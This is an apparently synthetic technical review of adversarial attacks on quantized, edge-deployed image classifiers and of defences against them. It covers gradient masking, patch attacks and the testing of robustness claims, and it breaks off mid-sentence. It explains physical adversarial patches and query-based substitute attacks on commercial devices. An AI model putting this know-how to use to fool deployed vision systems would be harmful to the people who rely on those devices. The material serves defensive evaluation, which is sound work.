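# Quantization-aware defences against adversarial attacks on edge-deployed neural networks

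## Quantized networks, adversarial patches and how defences are scored

A quantized neural network (QNN) is a neural network whose weights and activations can take only a small set of values, usually integers of 2 to 16 bits. The weights are the parameters that training adjusts, and the activations are the values that each layer passes to the next. Training normally uses 32-bit floating-point numbers (full precision). Engineers then quantize the network so that it can run on an edge device, such as a phone, camera, drone or microcontroller, that processes data itself instead of sending it to a server.

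Like other neural networks, quantized neural networks (QNNs) are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered to make the network misclassify them. The alteration may be a faint change to every pixel or an adversarial patch, a small, plainly visible pattern that the attacker can print and place in the scene. A quantization-aware defence accounts for the rounding that quantization introduces. This rounding can erase or enlarge the attacker's alteration, and it makes the network on the device slightly different from the one the defender trained.

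### Why edge devices run on integers

Memory is the most obvious limit. Bernhard, Moellic and Dutertre (2019), in *Impact of Low-bitwidth Quantization on the Adversarial Robustness for Embedded Neural Networks*, give the STM32F4 microcontroller as a typical case, with up to 384 kilobytes of working memory and 2 megabytes of flash storage. A network with a million weights needs 4 megabytes at 32 bits and 1 megabyte at 8 bits, so only the 8-bit version fits in flash.

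A running network uses most of its energy to multiply, add and move data. According to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021), going from 32 to 8 bits reduces memory use by a factor of 4 and the computation needed for matrix multiplication by a factor of 16.

Google's Coral Edge TPU, Qualcomm's Hexagon NPU and the NE16 accelerator run only quantized networks, according to Huckelberry, Garavagno and colleagues (2026) in *Breaking TinyML* (TinyML is machine learning on hardware that draws around a milliwatt). A defender who has trained a robust 32-bit network must quantize it before running it on one of these chips.

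The usual way to turn real numbers into integers is uniform affine quantization. It has three parameters: the scale $s$, which is the distance between neighbouring levels; the zero-point $z$, which is the integer that stands for real zero; and the bit-width $b$. A real value $x$ becomes the integer

$$x_{\text{int}} = \text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right) + z;\ 0,\ 2^b - 1\right)$$

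and that integer stands for the real value $\hat{x} = s\,(x_{\text{int}} - z)$. The clamp replaces anything below 0 with 0 and anything above $2^b - 1$ with $2^b - 1$.

A $b$-bit quantizer with scale $s$ and zero point $z$ covers the range from $-sz$ to $s(2^b - 1 - z)$. It clips values outside this range to the nearest end and rounds values inside it, which changes them by up to $s/2$. A larger scale widens the range and reduces clipping error, but it also makes the steps coarser and increases rounding error. For a range of 0 to 1, the step is 1/255 at 8 bits and 1/3 at 2 bits.

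The hardware gain comes from doing the arithmetic on the integers themselves. Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017), in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, worked out the scheme that TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices, adopted. If arrays 1 and 2 are the weights and the input activations, each entry of the output array 3 is

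$$q_3 = Z_3 + M \sum (q_1 - Z_1)(q_2 - Z_2), \qquad M = \frac{S_1 S_2}{S_3}$$

where each $q$ is an integer and each $S$ and $Z$ is a scale and a zero-point. Only $M$ is not an integer. It is a constant, so the developer computes it in advance, and the chip applies it as an integer multiplication followed by a bit shift. The products add up in a 32-bit accumulator, and the chip rounds the total back to 8 bits before the next layer. This last step matters for security: an attacker's change to the input passes through a fresh rounding at every layer, not just once at the camera.

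Quantizing a network to 8 bits usually reduces its accuracy only slightly. In tests by Nagel and colleagues, the image classifier ResNet-50 fell from 76.07% to 75.87% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark. But MobileNetV2, a network designed for phones, fell from 71.72% to 0.12% when they quantized it naively, because the weights in some of its channels are far larger than in others. Rescaling neighbouring layers to even out the ranges, and adjusting the biases to match, brought it back to 70.92%.

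### Quantizing after training, during training and at run time

Post-training quantization (PTQ) rounds the values in a trained 32-bit network to lower precision. The only real decision is where to set the ranges. The developer can get the range for weights directly from the weights, but activations depend on the input, so the developer runs a small calibration sample through the network and records the activations. Nagel and colleagues find that 500 to 1,000 unlabelled images are sufficient in most cases.

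The simplest rule, min-max, sets the range to the smallest and largest recorded values. This avoids clipping anything in the sample, but a single outlier widens the step for every other value. Other rules cut off the extremes or minimise the squared error. The choice of rule matters far more at 4 bits than at 8, where it has little effect. With 4-bit activations and 32-bit weights, ResNet-18 reached 18.82% accuracy under min-max and 59.07% under the best rule that Nagel and colleagues tried.

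In quantization-aware training (QAT), the forward pass rounds weights and activations as the device will, but the training program has to keep the weights themselves in floating point so that small updates can accumulate. On a grid with steps of 1/3, for example, a weight of 0.47 rounds to 1/3, and an update of 0.001 doesn't change the rounded value. The stored weight needs many such updates to cross 0.5, where the rounded value jumps to 2/3.

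There is a difficulty with gradients, the derivatives that tell training which way to move each weight. Rounding is a staircase function, so its derivative is zero on the steps and undefined at the jumps. The straight-through estimator (STE) gets around this by pretending, in the backward pass only, that rounding is the identity:

$$\frac{\partial \hat{x}}{\partial x} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ lies inside the range} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

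This is not true of the function, but it works well enough to train networks at very low precision. In *Learned Step Size Quantization*, Esser, McKinstry and colleagues (2019) used it to learn the step size along with the weights. Their 2-bit ResNet-18 reached 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 70.5% at full precision. SqueezeNext, a much more compact network, lost 14 points.

QAT requires labelled data and a full training run, which the survey *Neural Network Quantization for Efficient Inference* (2021) puts at hundreds of epochs (passes through the training data). The survey gives the lowest achievable precision as 1 bit for QAT and 4 bits for PTQ. *Exploring the Robustness and Transferability of Patch-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Guesmi, Ouni and Shafique, 2024) formulates QAT as minimising the loss over both the weights and the quantization parameters, and PTQ as minimising it over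 the quantization parameters alone. A defence that works by changing the weights can therefore be part of QAT, but under PTQ it has to be applied beforehand and survive the rounding.

Dynamic quantization is a variant that needs no calibration sample. The developer converts the weights to integers in advance, and the device computes the activation ranges afresh for each input. Guesmi and colleagues include 8-bit networks of this kind in their tests. One consequence is that the attacker's input helps to set the scale: a patch that causes one very large activation can widen the step for all the other values in the same array. (The word also has a second use. Costa and Pinto (2024), in *David and Goliath*, call the bit-width "dynamic" because the split between integer and fractional bits differs from layer to layer.)

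### Pixel-level attacks and patches

A pixel-level attack makes a small change to the whole image and keeps every pixel within a fixed distance $\epsilon$ of its original value. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $J$ is the network's loss on image $x$ with correct label $y$, so each pixel moves by $\epsilon$ in whichever direction increases the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and after each one pulls the image back within the limit. A common limit, and the one that Guesmi and colleagues set, is 8/255, or eight brightness levels out of 255. (They print FGSM with a minus sign, which would lower the loss and help the network. Their PGD formula has the plus sign, and their pixel-level tests use PGD, so the slip probably affects nothing.)

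A patch attack drops the limit on size and restricts the area instead. With a mask $M$ that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and patch contents $P$,

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x(1 - M) + P \cdot M$$

where the multiplications go pixel by pixel. The patch replaces what was there, and $P$ can take any value that a pixel can take. Three patch attacks recur in tests on QNNs, and they differ in what they optimise:

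- LAVAN, from Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, maximises the network's score for a target class minus its score for the class that it currently predicts.
- Google's adversarial patch (GAP), from Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, maximises the average log-probability of a target class over random images, positions, sizes and rotations.
- The deformable patch representation (DPR), from Chen, Li and colleagues, in *Shape Matters*, optimises the outline of the patch together with its colours, and adds a penalty when the area exceeds a set limit.

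The averaging in GAP makes it usable as a physical attack, because the attacker does not need to know in advance what else will be in the picture. When Brown and colleagues printed a patch and laid it on a table beside a banana, the classifier's output changed from "banana" with 97% confidence to "toaster" with 99%.

LAVAN patches cover about 2% of the image, whereas GAP needs roughly 10% to work reliably. A LAVAN patch made for one image stops working if it moves by a single pixel, so Karmon and colleagues also made a universal version, which they trained on random images and positions. They tested some patches with values outside the normal pixel range, but no printer could reproduce these, so only their results for patches within that range are relevant to cameras.

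Patch sizes need some care when the images are small. Many QNN tests use CIFAR-10, whose images are 32 by 32 pixels. A 6 by 6 pixel patch covers 3.5% of such an image, and a 10 by 10 patch almost 10%.

### What rounding does to a perturbation

With 2 bits and a range of 0 to 1, the quantizer above has levels at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the boundaries between them lie at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6. We apply the same pixel-level change of 8/255, about 0.031, to two different values, and then a patch to a third.

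| Cause | Value before | Value after | Rounded before | Rounded after | Change after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.40 | 0.431 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 8/255 | 0.49 | 0.521 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.333 |
| Patch | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 |

Adding 0.031 to 0.40 has no effect after rounding, because 0.40 and 0.431 round to the same level. Adding 0.031 to 0.49 crosses a boundary, so the change grows to 0.333, about tenfold. Bernhard and colleagues named this effect quantization shift. The patch moves its value by 0.9, more than a whole step, so it must cross at least one boundary and rounding cannot erase it.

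Coarse rounding leaves the average size of a pixel-level attack unchanged but destroys its pattern. If the values lie evenly between 0 and 1, a change of 8/255 crosses a rounding boundary about 9% of the time. Rounding removes the change in the other 91% of cases and makes it ten times larger when it crosses a boundary, so the average change is still about 0.031. The attacker computed many small, coordinated changes, but the quantized network receives a few large ones in places the attacker did not choose.

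That matters most for attacks computed on the 32-bit network and then applied to the quantized one. Costa and Pinto also say that quantization attenuates or amplifies noise, depending on the size of the noise. They add that 8-bit networks put more 32-bit values into the same bucket than 16-bit networks do, so the shift is stronger at 8 bits.

The example needs two qualifications. At 8 bits, one step on the pixel scale is 1/255, so a change of 8/255 spans eight steps and rounding does not remove it. Also, a "2-bit network" rarely rounds its pixels to 2 bits. Esser and colleagues keep the first and last layers at 8 bits, which they describe as standard practice, so the coarse rounding acts on activations deeper in the network. Each of those activations combines many pixels, and whether a patch changes them much depends on what the network has learned. Clipping also limits the patch's effect,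 because an activation driven to ten times the range stays at the top level. The arithmetic is a reason to expect patches to survive low precision better than pixel-level changes do, but only tests can show how much of the effect remains.

### Why robust accuracy is not 100 minus the attack success rate

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified inputs that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the same share for attacked inputs. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack achieves its goal, so lower is better for the defender. Robust accuracy and ASR add up to 100% if ASR is defined as the classification error rate, as Chen and colleagues define it for untargeted attacks, which only need to cause any wrong answer.

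The trouble is that this definition credits the attacker with mistakes that the network would have made anyway. In one test by Guesmi and colleagues, a 32-bit network had 74.45% clean accuracy and 25.73% robust accuracy under a patch. As an error rate, the ASR is 74.27%. But even with no patch at all, the same definition would give an "attack success rate" of 25.55%. The alternative is to count only the images that the network got right beforehand. Then the ASR is (74.45 − 25.73) / 74.45, or 65.4%, and the relation becomes

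$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{ASR})$$

provided that the patch never turns a wrong answer into a right one. Some authors report the plain drop in accuracy, which here is 48.7 points. So a single experiment can yield 74%, 65% or 49%, all of them correct.

Chen and colleagues may be closer to the second definition than their wording suggests. They report an ASR of 0.5% for a small square patch on ResNet-152, which misclassifies about a fifth of clean ImageNet images, so their sample probably contained only images that the network classified correctly without the patch.

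Which errors the attack success rate (ASR) counts matters for QNNs because lower precision usually reduces clean accuracy. The 2-bit SqueezeNext from Esser and colleagues has an error rate 14 percentage points higher than its full-precision version, so an ASR that counts all errors would be 14 points higher even without an attack. If ASR instead covers only images the model classifies correctly before the attack, a defence that reduces clean accuracy can improve ASR without giving the user any more correct answers.

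The two measures differ further under targeted attacks. If the attacker wants "toaster" and the network classifies a picture of a banana as "volcano", the attack has failed but the network is still wrong. Karmon and colleagues report three figures for the same universal patches on the same images. The network gave the target class at least 90% confidence in 28.3% of cases, ranked it first in 74.1%, and stopped predicting the original class in 78.9%. An ASR figure means very little without the criterion for success. The terms are also used inconsistently in print. Guesmi and colleagues refer in their text to "success rates as low as 19.61%" for 8-bit models, but their table lists 19.61% as accuracy on attacked inputs.

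### What an attacker can do with the device in hand

A score also depends on what the attacker could do. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial input on one network, often the 32-bit version, and uses it on another. This requires no access to the device, only a network that is similar enough. It is also the easiest attack to simulate, which is one reason it is so common in tests.

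A direct white-box attack works on the target network itself. Costa and Pinto define it as one in which the attacker has full access to the architecture and parameters, including the scales and zero-points. They argue that such attacks are impossible on 8-bit models for microcontrollers running TensorFlow Lite Micro, because the position of the fractional point varies within a layer and exact gradients do not exist. An attacker would have to convert the network back to 32 bits, attack that version and apply the result to the 8-bit model, which is a transfer attack.

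This claim seems too strong. Exact gradients of a step function are useless at any precision, and quantization-aware training works without them. Jacob and colleagues designed their scheme so that a floating-point simulation closely matches the integer arithmetic. An attacker who knows the scales and zero-points could presumably rebuild that simulation and differentiate it with the straight-through estimator. The obstacle seems to be more a lack of tools than a fundamental limit.

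Query-based attacks need no gradients. The attacker submits inputs, observes the outputs and adjusts the inputs accordingly. Costa and Pinto call these attacks gray-box when the network returns its class probabilities and black-box when it returns only the final decision. The distinction matters at the edge because small devices rarely expose probabilities.

Anyone who can buy the product has at least black-box access, with as many queries as time allows. Huckelberry and colleagues describe an attacker who bypasses the camera, feeds images straight into the sensor interface and reads the decision from an output pin. The attacker doesn't know the weights but knows that the network uses 8-bit integers, and has relevant unlabelled images. With 50,000 queries, the attacker trains a substitute network that matches the device's decisions on 82% to 84% of inputs, then runs ordinary white-box attacks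 on the substitute.

On three commercial boards, the CIFAR-10 queries took between half an hour and 3.4 hours. The Square Attack, a gray-box method that runs a new random search for every image, would have needed between 9.3 and 135.6 hours. If the buyer can also read the weights from flash memory, the attack becomes white-box.

Huckelberry and colleagues point out that many embedded products are difficult or impossible to update, and that a printed adversarial pattern keeps working wherever the same model runs. An attacker can buy one doorbell, study it at home and use the resulting sticker against every other doorbell that runs that model.

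In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and optimises against the defended network as a whole, which is a stricter condition than white-box access to the weights alone. Most earlier patch defences cleaned up the image before classification, and *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple white-box attacks easily broke them by taking the cleaning step into account.

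Against a QNN, an adaptive attacker would optimise the patch at the bit-width the device uses, with the STE in place of the missing gradients. If the defence switches between bit-widths, the attacker would average over them, much as GAP averages over positions. Even then, the attack may fail only because the gradients were misleading, which is known as gradient masking, so a careful test repeats it with a gradient-free method. A defence tested only with a patch from the 32-bit network has not been tested against an attacker who has the device.

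## Low precision as a defence, 2017 to 2020

Between 2017 and 2020, several groups tested quantized neural networks (QNNs) against pixel-level attacks and measured much higher robust accuracy than on 32-bit networks. Most of the gain turned out to come from gradient masking, meaning that the attacks failed to find adversarial inputs that still existed.

### Binarized networks

*Attacking Binarized Neural Networks* (Galloway, Taylor and Moussa, 2017) studied the extreme case of low precision, in which every weight and activation in the hidden layers is either −1 or +1. One common explanation for why neural networks are vulnerable is that they are too linear: a layer adds up thousands of products, so thousands of tiny pixel changes with the right signs add up to a large one. Binarized networks jump between values and are hard to train with gradients, so Galloway and colleagues suspected that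 they would also be hard to attack with gradients.

They tested this mostly on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. Besides a 32-bit and a plain binary network they trained a third version, in which a small learned scalar shrinks the activations in the hidden layers. These are the accuracies of their largest networks under FGSM with $\epsilon = 0.3$, or 30% of the brightness range:

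| Network | White-box attack | Attack from a substitute network |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 17% | 73% |
| Binary | 78% | 39% |
| Binary with learned scalar | 16% | 54% |

Binarization appears to be an excellent defence only in the white-box column, and even there, adding one scalar per layer removes the whole gain. The scaled network is just as binary and slightly more accurate on clean digits. In the other column, the attacker never saw the weights and instead trained a substitute on the target's outputs, starting from 150 images. This attacker did worse than the white-box attacker against the 32-bit network, as expected, but much better against the plain binary network.

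Galloway and colleagues also used the Carlini-Wagner (CW) attack, which searches over many steps for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class. After 100 steps, nearly all the 32-bit networks had zero accuracy, while the largest plain binary network kept 22%. A binary network that drew one layer's weights at random on every run kept up to 71%. After 1,000 steps, accuracy was about 19% for plain binary networks and 38% for the randomized one. Low precision did not prevent the attack, but the 1,000-step attack took about a hundred times as long as training the network, which they considered a substantial effort for an attacker.

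They suspected that two kinds of gradient masking explained part of the gains. The first comes from the size of the weights. Weights of ±1 are much larger than ordinary weights, and the logits (the class scores that the softmax function turns into probabilities) were about four times as large as in the other networks. The softmax then gives one class a probability of almost exactly 1, and the gradient vanishes. The second comes from the jumps, which make the gradient discontinuous. They thought this second kind was harder to overcome. They also credited binarization with some real benefit, because it acts as a regularizer and may give better decision boundaries.

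### Quantized activations and adversarial training

Confidence in low precision was probably highest in 2018. In *Defend Deep Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples*, Rakin, Yi and colleagues (2018) combined quantized activations with adversarial training, in which the network is trained on attacked images. They passed each activation through the tanh function, which squeezes any number into the range −1 to 1, and rounded the result to 1, 2 or 3 bits. They argued that rounding stops small changes from growing as they pass through the layers.

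On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with 32-bit activations kept 48.7% accuracy under PGD. It kept 72.4% with 1-bit activations and 79.83% with 2-bit activations whose rounding thresholds were learned during training. Zeroth-order optimization (ZOO), an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs, succeeded on 81.75% of images at 32 bits and on none at 1, 2 or 3 bits. Rakin and colleagues explained that the quantization function prevented ZOO from approximating the gradient, and they counted this as a success for the defence. The result reads better as a sign that quantization obstructed gradient estimation than as evidence that the network was robust.

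### Why rounding stops a gradient attack

The derivative of a quantizer $Q$ at a value $x$ is the limit of

$$\frac{Q(x+h) - Q(x-h)}{2h}$$

as $h$ shrinks towards zero. Take the earlier 2-bit quantizer, with boundaries at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6.

1. At $x = 0.40$ with $h = 0.05$, both 0.35 and 0.45 round to 1/3. The difference is 0, and a smaller $h$ gives 0 again, so the derivative is exactly 0. The same holds everywhere except on the three boundaries.
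2. At $x = 0.50$ the two sides round to 1/3 and 2/3, so the quotient is $1/(6h)$. That is about 17 for $h = 0.01$ and 167 for $h = 0.001$. It grows without limit, so no derivative exists.
3. To get the gradient at the input, the chain rule multiplies the derivatives of all the steps in between. If every path from the pixels to the loss passes through a rounding step, every product contains a zero, whatever the other layers do.
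4. FGSM then adds $\epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(0) = 0$ to each pixel. The "adversarial" image is the original image, and the robust accuracy equals the clean accuracy.

None of these steps depends on whether the network is vulnerable. A derivative describes only infinitely small changes, so it doesn't capture the effect of the finite changes an attacker makes. For example, adding 0.12 to 0.40 still moves the rounded value from 1/3 to 2/3.

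Suppose a 32-bit classifier that any attack can fool is given an 8-bit rounding step at its input. Stored images already have 8-bit pixels, so the classifier's output stays the same for all of them, including adversarial ones. The classifier is no safer, but plain FGSM now fails on every image because the gradient at the input is zero almost everywhere.

Most quantized neural networks (QNNs) are trained with a straight-through estimator (STE), which also gives attacks an approximate gradient. Attacks that use this gradient partly succeed, which makes gradient masking harder to notice.

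### Five warning signs

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradients that were useless to an attacker. They broke six completely and one partially. They distinguished shattered gradients, which are missing or wrong because of a step such as rounding; stochastic gradients, which change from run to run; and gradients that vanish or explode over a long computation.

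Their remedy for shattered gradients is to attack through the STE or another smooth approximation of the rounding. Each step is slightly wrong, but over many iterations the steps still lead to an adversarial image. This attack defeated a defence that reduced the bit depth of input images.

It also defeated thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, the encoding had kept 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against its designers' own attack, but it kept only 30% under the new one. That was less than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the encoding. The encoded network had gained little from adversarial training because the attack used in training was weak.

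Athalye and colleagues list five signs that point to masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails to reach 100% success.
- Random sampling finds adversarial inputs where the gradient attack finds none.
- A larger permitted change does not raise the success rate.

The results from Rakin and colleagues show two signs of gradient masking. Their 2-bit network with learned thresholds had 76.37% accuracy under one-step FGSM and 79.83% under iterative PGD, although PGD is normally the stronger attack. Adversarial examples made on a substitute network with a different architecture, VGG-16, reduced a 2-bit network's accuracy to 60.46% without using that network's gradients.

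Lin, Gan and Han (2019) repeated the experiment with a control in *Defensive Quantization*. They trained three ResNet-18 networks on PGD-attacked images. Two had 2-bit activations, one using tanh and the other ReLU6, which clips activations to the range 0 to 6.

| Activations | Clean | White-box PGD | Black-box PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 83.47% | 50.51% | 65.58% |
| 2-bit, tanh | 81.60% | 71.03% | 61.57% |
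| 2-bit, ReLU6 | 78.97% | 48.90% | 59.44% |

Others can reproduce the white-box gain of 20 points, but it appears only with tanh, and the same network does worse than the 32-bit one under the black-box attack. Tanh is almost flat for large inputs (its slope at 5 is about 0.0002), so gradients that pass through it shrink to nearly nothing. With ReLU6, both this gradient masking and the gain disappear. Lin and colleagues concluded that simple quantization slightly hurts robustness.

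### Weights or activations?

A network can have coarse weights, coarse activations or both, and the early work rarely separated them. Bernhard and colleagues did. On CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they trained networks at 1 to 4 bits in two versions, one with only the weights quantized and one with the activations quantized as well ("full" below). They then ran three attacks that use gradients and two that do not. The basic iterative method (BIM) is PGD without the random start. The accuracies on CIFAR-10 include these:

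| Attack | Gradients? | 32-bit | 2-bit, weights only | 2-bit, full | 1-bit, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% | 88% | 87% | 79% |
| FGSM | Yes | 12% | 18% | 19% | 66% |
| BIM | Yes | 7% | 8% | 6% | 66% |
| CW | Yes | 3% | 6% | 6% | 11% |
| SPSA | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| ZOO | No | 0% | 0% | 83% | 56% |

Quantizing only the weights gave no noticeable protection at any bit-width. The 1-bit network with quantized activations resisted FGSM and BIM, as Galloway and colleagues had found. But CW reduced its accuracy to 11%, and SPSA, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 16%, so the 66% result reflected the weakness of FGSM and BIM.

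ZOO is the odd entry because it fools the network on every image when only the weights are coarse, but on hardly any when the 2-bit network also has coarse activations, although CW breaks that same network. ZOO estimates the gradient by changing one pixel slightly in each direction and comparing the outputs, which is the quotient above with a small fixed $h$. The estimate is zero if no activation crosses a rounding boundary and very large if one does, because the output jumps. CW avoids this problem because it gets its gradient from the STE, which ignores the steps. SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) also works from outputs alone, but it changes all the pixels at once in random directions, and Bernhard and colleagues suppose that this copes better with a jagged function. A gradient-free attack is therefore not automatically a good test for masking, since ZOO failed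 for the same reason that a true gradient would.

Their second piece of evidence is weaker. When ZOO fooled a fully quantized network, it usually needed a smaller change than CW, so they infer that ZOO's gradients were more accurate on these networks. But the average change was calculated only from successful attacks, and ZOO succeeded on few images, perhaps just those already close to a decision boundary. The pattern also does not hold at 4 bits on CIFAR-10, where ZOO's changes were larger than CW's.

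One finding in favour of low precision did hold up, namely that FGSM, BIM and SPSA examples transferred poorly between networks of different bit-widths. This is partly because of quantization shift and partly because the networks' input gradients point in different directions. Bernhard and colleagues found the gradients of their networks to be nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities close to 0. CW examples transferred better when the attacker accepted a larger change to the input, except to or from a fully binarized network.

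They used this to build a defence in which five networks (one 32-bit and four quantized) classify each image, and the system gives no answer unless enough of them agree. It gave an answer for 87% of clean CIFAR-10 images and rejected or correctly classified 60% of the CW examples made on the 32-bit network. They say it is useless against an attacker who knows how the device implements the model.

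Results on transfer attacks conflict. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that masking in heavily quantized networks gives a false sense of security, but also states that transfer attacks often succeed more against quantized targets than against full-precision ones. The binary MNIST networks fit that claim, but the networks of Bernhard and colleagues do not. However, the MNIST attack used a substitute trained on the target's own outputs and allowed perturbations about ten times larger. Poor transfer seems to depend on the particular substitute and perturbation budget, so relying on it would be risky.

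### One scalar repairs the attack

It remained unclear why gradients failed so badly in binary networks, even with the straight-through estimator (STE), and whether these networks had any real robustness apart from that failure. Gupta and Ajanthan (2022) answered both questions for the 1-bit case in *Improved Gradient based Adversarial Attacks for Quantized Networks*, which first circulated in 2020.

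They first measured the apparent robustness. Under PGD with a limit of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a 32-bit ResNet-18 had 0% accuracy and one with binary weights had 26.98%, which fell to 17.91% when the attack was restarted from 20 random points. A VGG-16 with binary weights and activations kept 78.01%. They then ran three of the checks for gradient masking. Two showed signs of it: more iterations did not help the attack, and adversarial examples made on a 32-bit counterpart fooled the network more often than the white-box attack did. The third showed no sign of masking, because a larger permitted change raised the attack's success rate. They attributed this increase to the random first step of PGD, which gets larger with the limit and needs no gradient.

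The explanation comes from writing the gradient as a product of two parts:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x} = \psi J, \qquad \psi = -(y - p)^T$$

Here $J$ is the Jacobian, the matrix that measures how each logit responds to each pixel, and $\psi$ is the error signal, the difference between the predicted probabilities $p$ and the correct answer $y$ (1 for the correct class, 0 for the rest). The attack fails if either is close to zero. In a network with ±1 weights, signals grow from layer to layer. The average singular value of $J$, a measure of how much it stretches a change, was about 35 for the ResNet-18 with binary weights and 8 for the 32-bit one. Large signals produce large logits, which give the predicted class a probability of 1. If the image is correctly classified, $\psi$ is then zero, so the gradient vanishes even though the Jacobian is large.

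The repair is to multiply all the logits by one positive number $\beta$ before computing the loss. This leaves their order unchanged, so the network classifies every image exactly as before. The gradient becomes $\psi(\beta)\,\beta J$. If $\beta$ is too large, the error signal vanishes; if it is too close to zero, $\beta J$ becomes negligible. Suppose there are two classes and the correct one's logit is 120 higher. The wrong class has a probability of about $10^{-52}$, which a 32-bit number cannot represent, so the computer stores 0 and the gradient is 0. With $\beta = 1/35$, the difference shrinks to 3.4 and the probability of the wrong class rises to about 3%, which is large enough to give an attack a usable gradient.

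Gupta and Ajanthan choose $\beta$ in two ways. Network Jacobian scaling sets it to 1 divided by the average singular value of $J$, and lowers it further if the correct class would still have a probability above 99%. Hessian norm scaling tries 100 values for each image and keeps the one at which the gradient is most sensitive to changes in the input. The first method adds almost no time to FGSM, and the second takes less than a tenth of a second per image.

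Five CIFAR-10 architectures with binary weights kept between 9% and 47% accuracy under the original PGD, but the repaired PGD reduced all five to 0.00%. When the activations were also binary, the repaired attack reduced four architectures to below 0.5%, including the VGG-16 that had kept 78.01% under the original. On CIFAR-100, which is harder, no tested network kept more than 2.73% accuracy under the repaired attack.

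Vanishing gradients don't fully explain why the repair makes PGD more effective. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, and multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its signs. For the ResNet-18 with binary weights, the measurements fit the vanishing-gradient explanation, since part of the input gradient was exactly zero before the repair and practically none of it was afterwards. With binary activations, the gradient was not zero before the repair, yet the repair still reduced accuracy under attack from 8.57% to 0.03%. This is probably because $\beta$ also changes how much weight each wrong class gets in $\psi$, and therefore the direction of the attack.

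Adversarially trained binary networks kept about 40% accuracy under the repaired attack, against 47% for a 32-bit network trained the same way, so their robustness came from the training and binarization reduced it. The experiments cover only binary networks. Gupta and Ajanthan expected gradient masking in multi-bit networks with poor signal propagation too, but they found none in binary ImageNet networks that keep the first and last layers in floating point and rescale each layer, where ordinary PGD succeeded completely. An ordinary 4-bit or 8-bit quantizer also has a scale that keeps weights near their original size, so oversized logits are presumably rare there, although the activations still have steps.

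### Tests for any later claim

A QNN's robustness figure may reflect the strength of the network or the weakness of the attack. These tests distinguish the two, and each has shown that at least one of the defences above, or a closely related one, appeared robust only because the attack was weak.

1. Attack the quantized network itself through the STE, with enough iterations for the result to stop changing. Repeat the attack with rescaled logits, since that costs almost nothing.
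2. Run a gradient-free attack that copes with steps, such as SPSA. A failed ZOO attack does not count.
3. Transfer attacks from the 32-bit version and from a substitute trained on the device's answers. If either does better than the white-box attack, the white-box figure is wrong.
4. Raise the limit until the attacker can change anything. Accuracy has to fall to zero. For a patch, this means enlarging it until it covers the picture.
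5. If the defence involves chance, average the gradient over many random draws at every step. Athalye and colleagues needed only ten draws to bring a defence that randomly switched off activations to 0%.
6. Compare with a 32-bit network that had the same adversarial training, and count an image as safe only if it survives every attack.

Passing the five original checks does not rule out gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, examined a defence that adds learned noise to the weights and passes all five. On 100 ImageNet classes, the defence raised accuracy under PGD from 50.94% to 60.60%. When they averaged the gradient over 25 draws of the noise, accuracy fell to 44.50%, below that of the same network without the noise.

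## Building quantization into robust training, 2019 to 2026

Since low precision gives little protection by itself, a defender has to train the network to resist attacks. Adversarial training is the oldest method and the one best supported by evidence on quantized neural networks (QNNs). It is less clear whether the defender must train the quantized network itself or can train at 32 bits and quantize afterwards.

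### Defensive Quantization

Lin and colleagues, who had traced an apparent gain in robustness to tanh activations, also proposed their own defence, Defensive Quantization (DQ). They started from the finding that quantizing activations can make a network less robust. A Wide ResNet with 5-bit activations matched the 32-bit version on clean CIFAR-10 images but did 9 points worse under FGSM, and a VGG-16 did 25 points worse. This was puzzling because reducing the colour depth of an image removes some adversarial perturbations, so rounding the activations inside the network ought to remove more.

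To find out why, they compared the activations $A$ of clean images with the activations $A^{adv}$ of attacked ones:

$$D = \frac{\lVert A - A^{adv} \rVert_2}{\lVert A \rVert_2}$$

After the first layer, 3-bit rounding reduced this distance for attacks that changed pixels by up to about 3 brightness levels out of 255, and increased it for stronger attacks. The distance also grew from layer to layer, faster at lower precision.

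Quantization shift occurs inside the network. Some activations always lie close to a rounding boundary, so even a weak perturbation partly survives rounding, and the next layer's weights can amplify it. Once the typical change in an activation exceeds about half a quantization step, rounding makes the change larger.

This threshold may explain why the early results conflicted. The review *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lists both positive and negative effects of plain quantization. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Quantized Neural Networks*, Gorsline, Smith and Merkel (2021) found that whether quantization improves or reduces robustness depends on the strength of the attack.

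DQ tries to keep the perturbation small enough for rounding to remove it. It does so through the Lipschitz constant, the smallest $k$ for which

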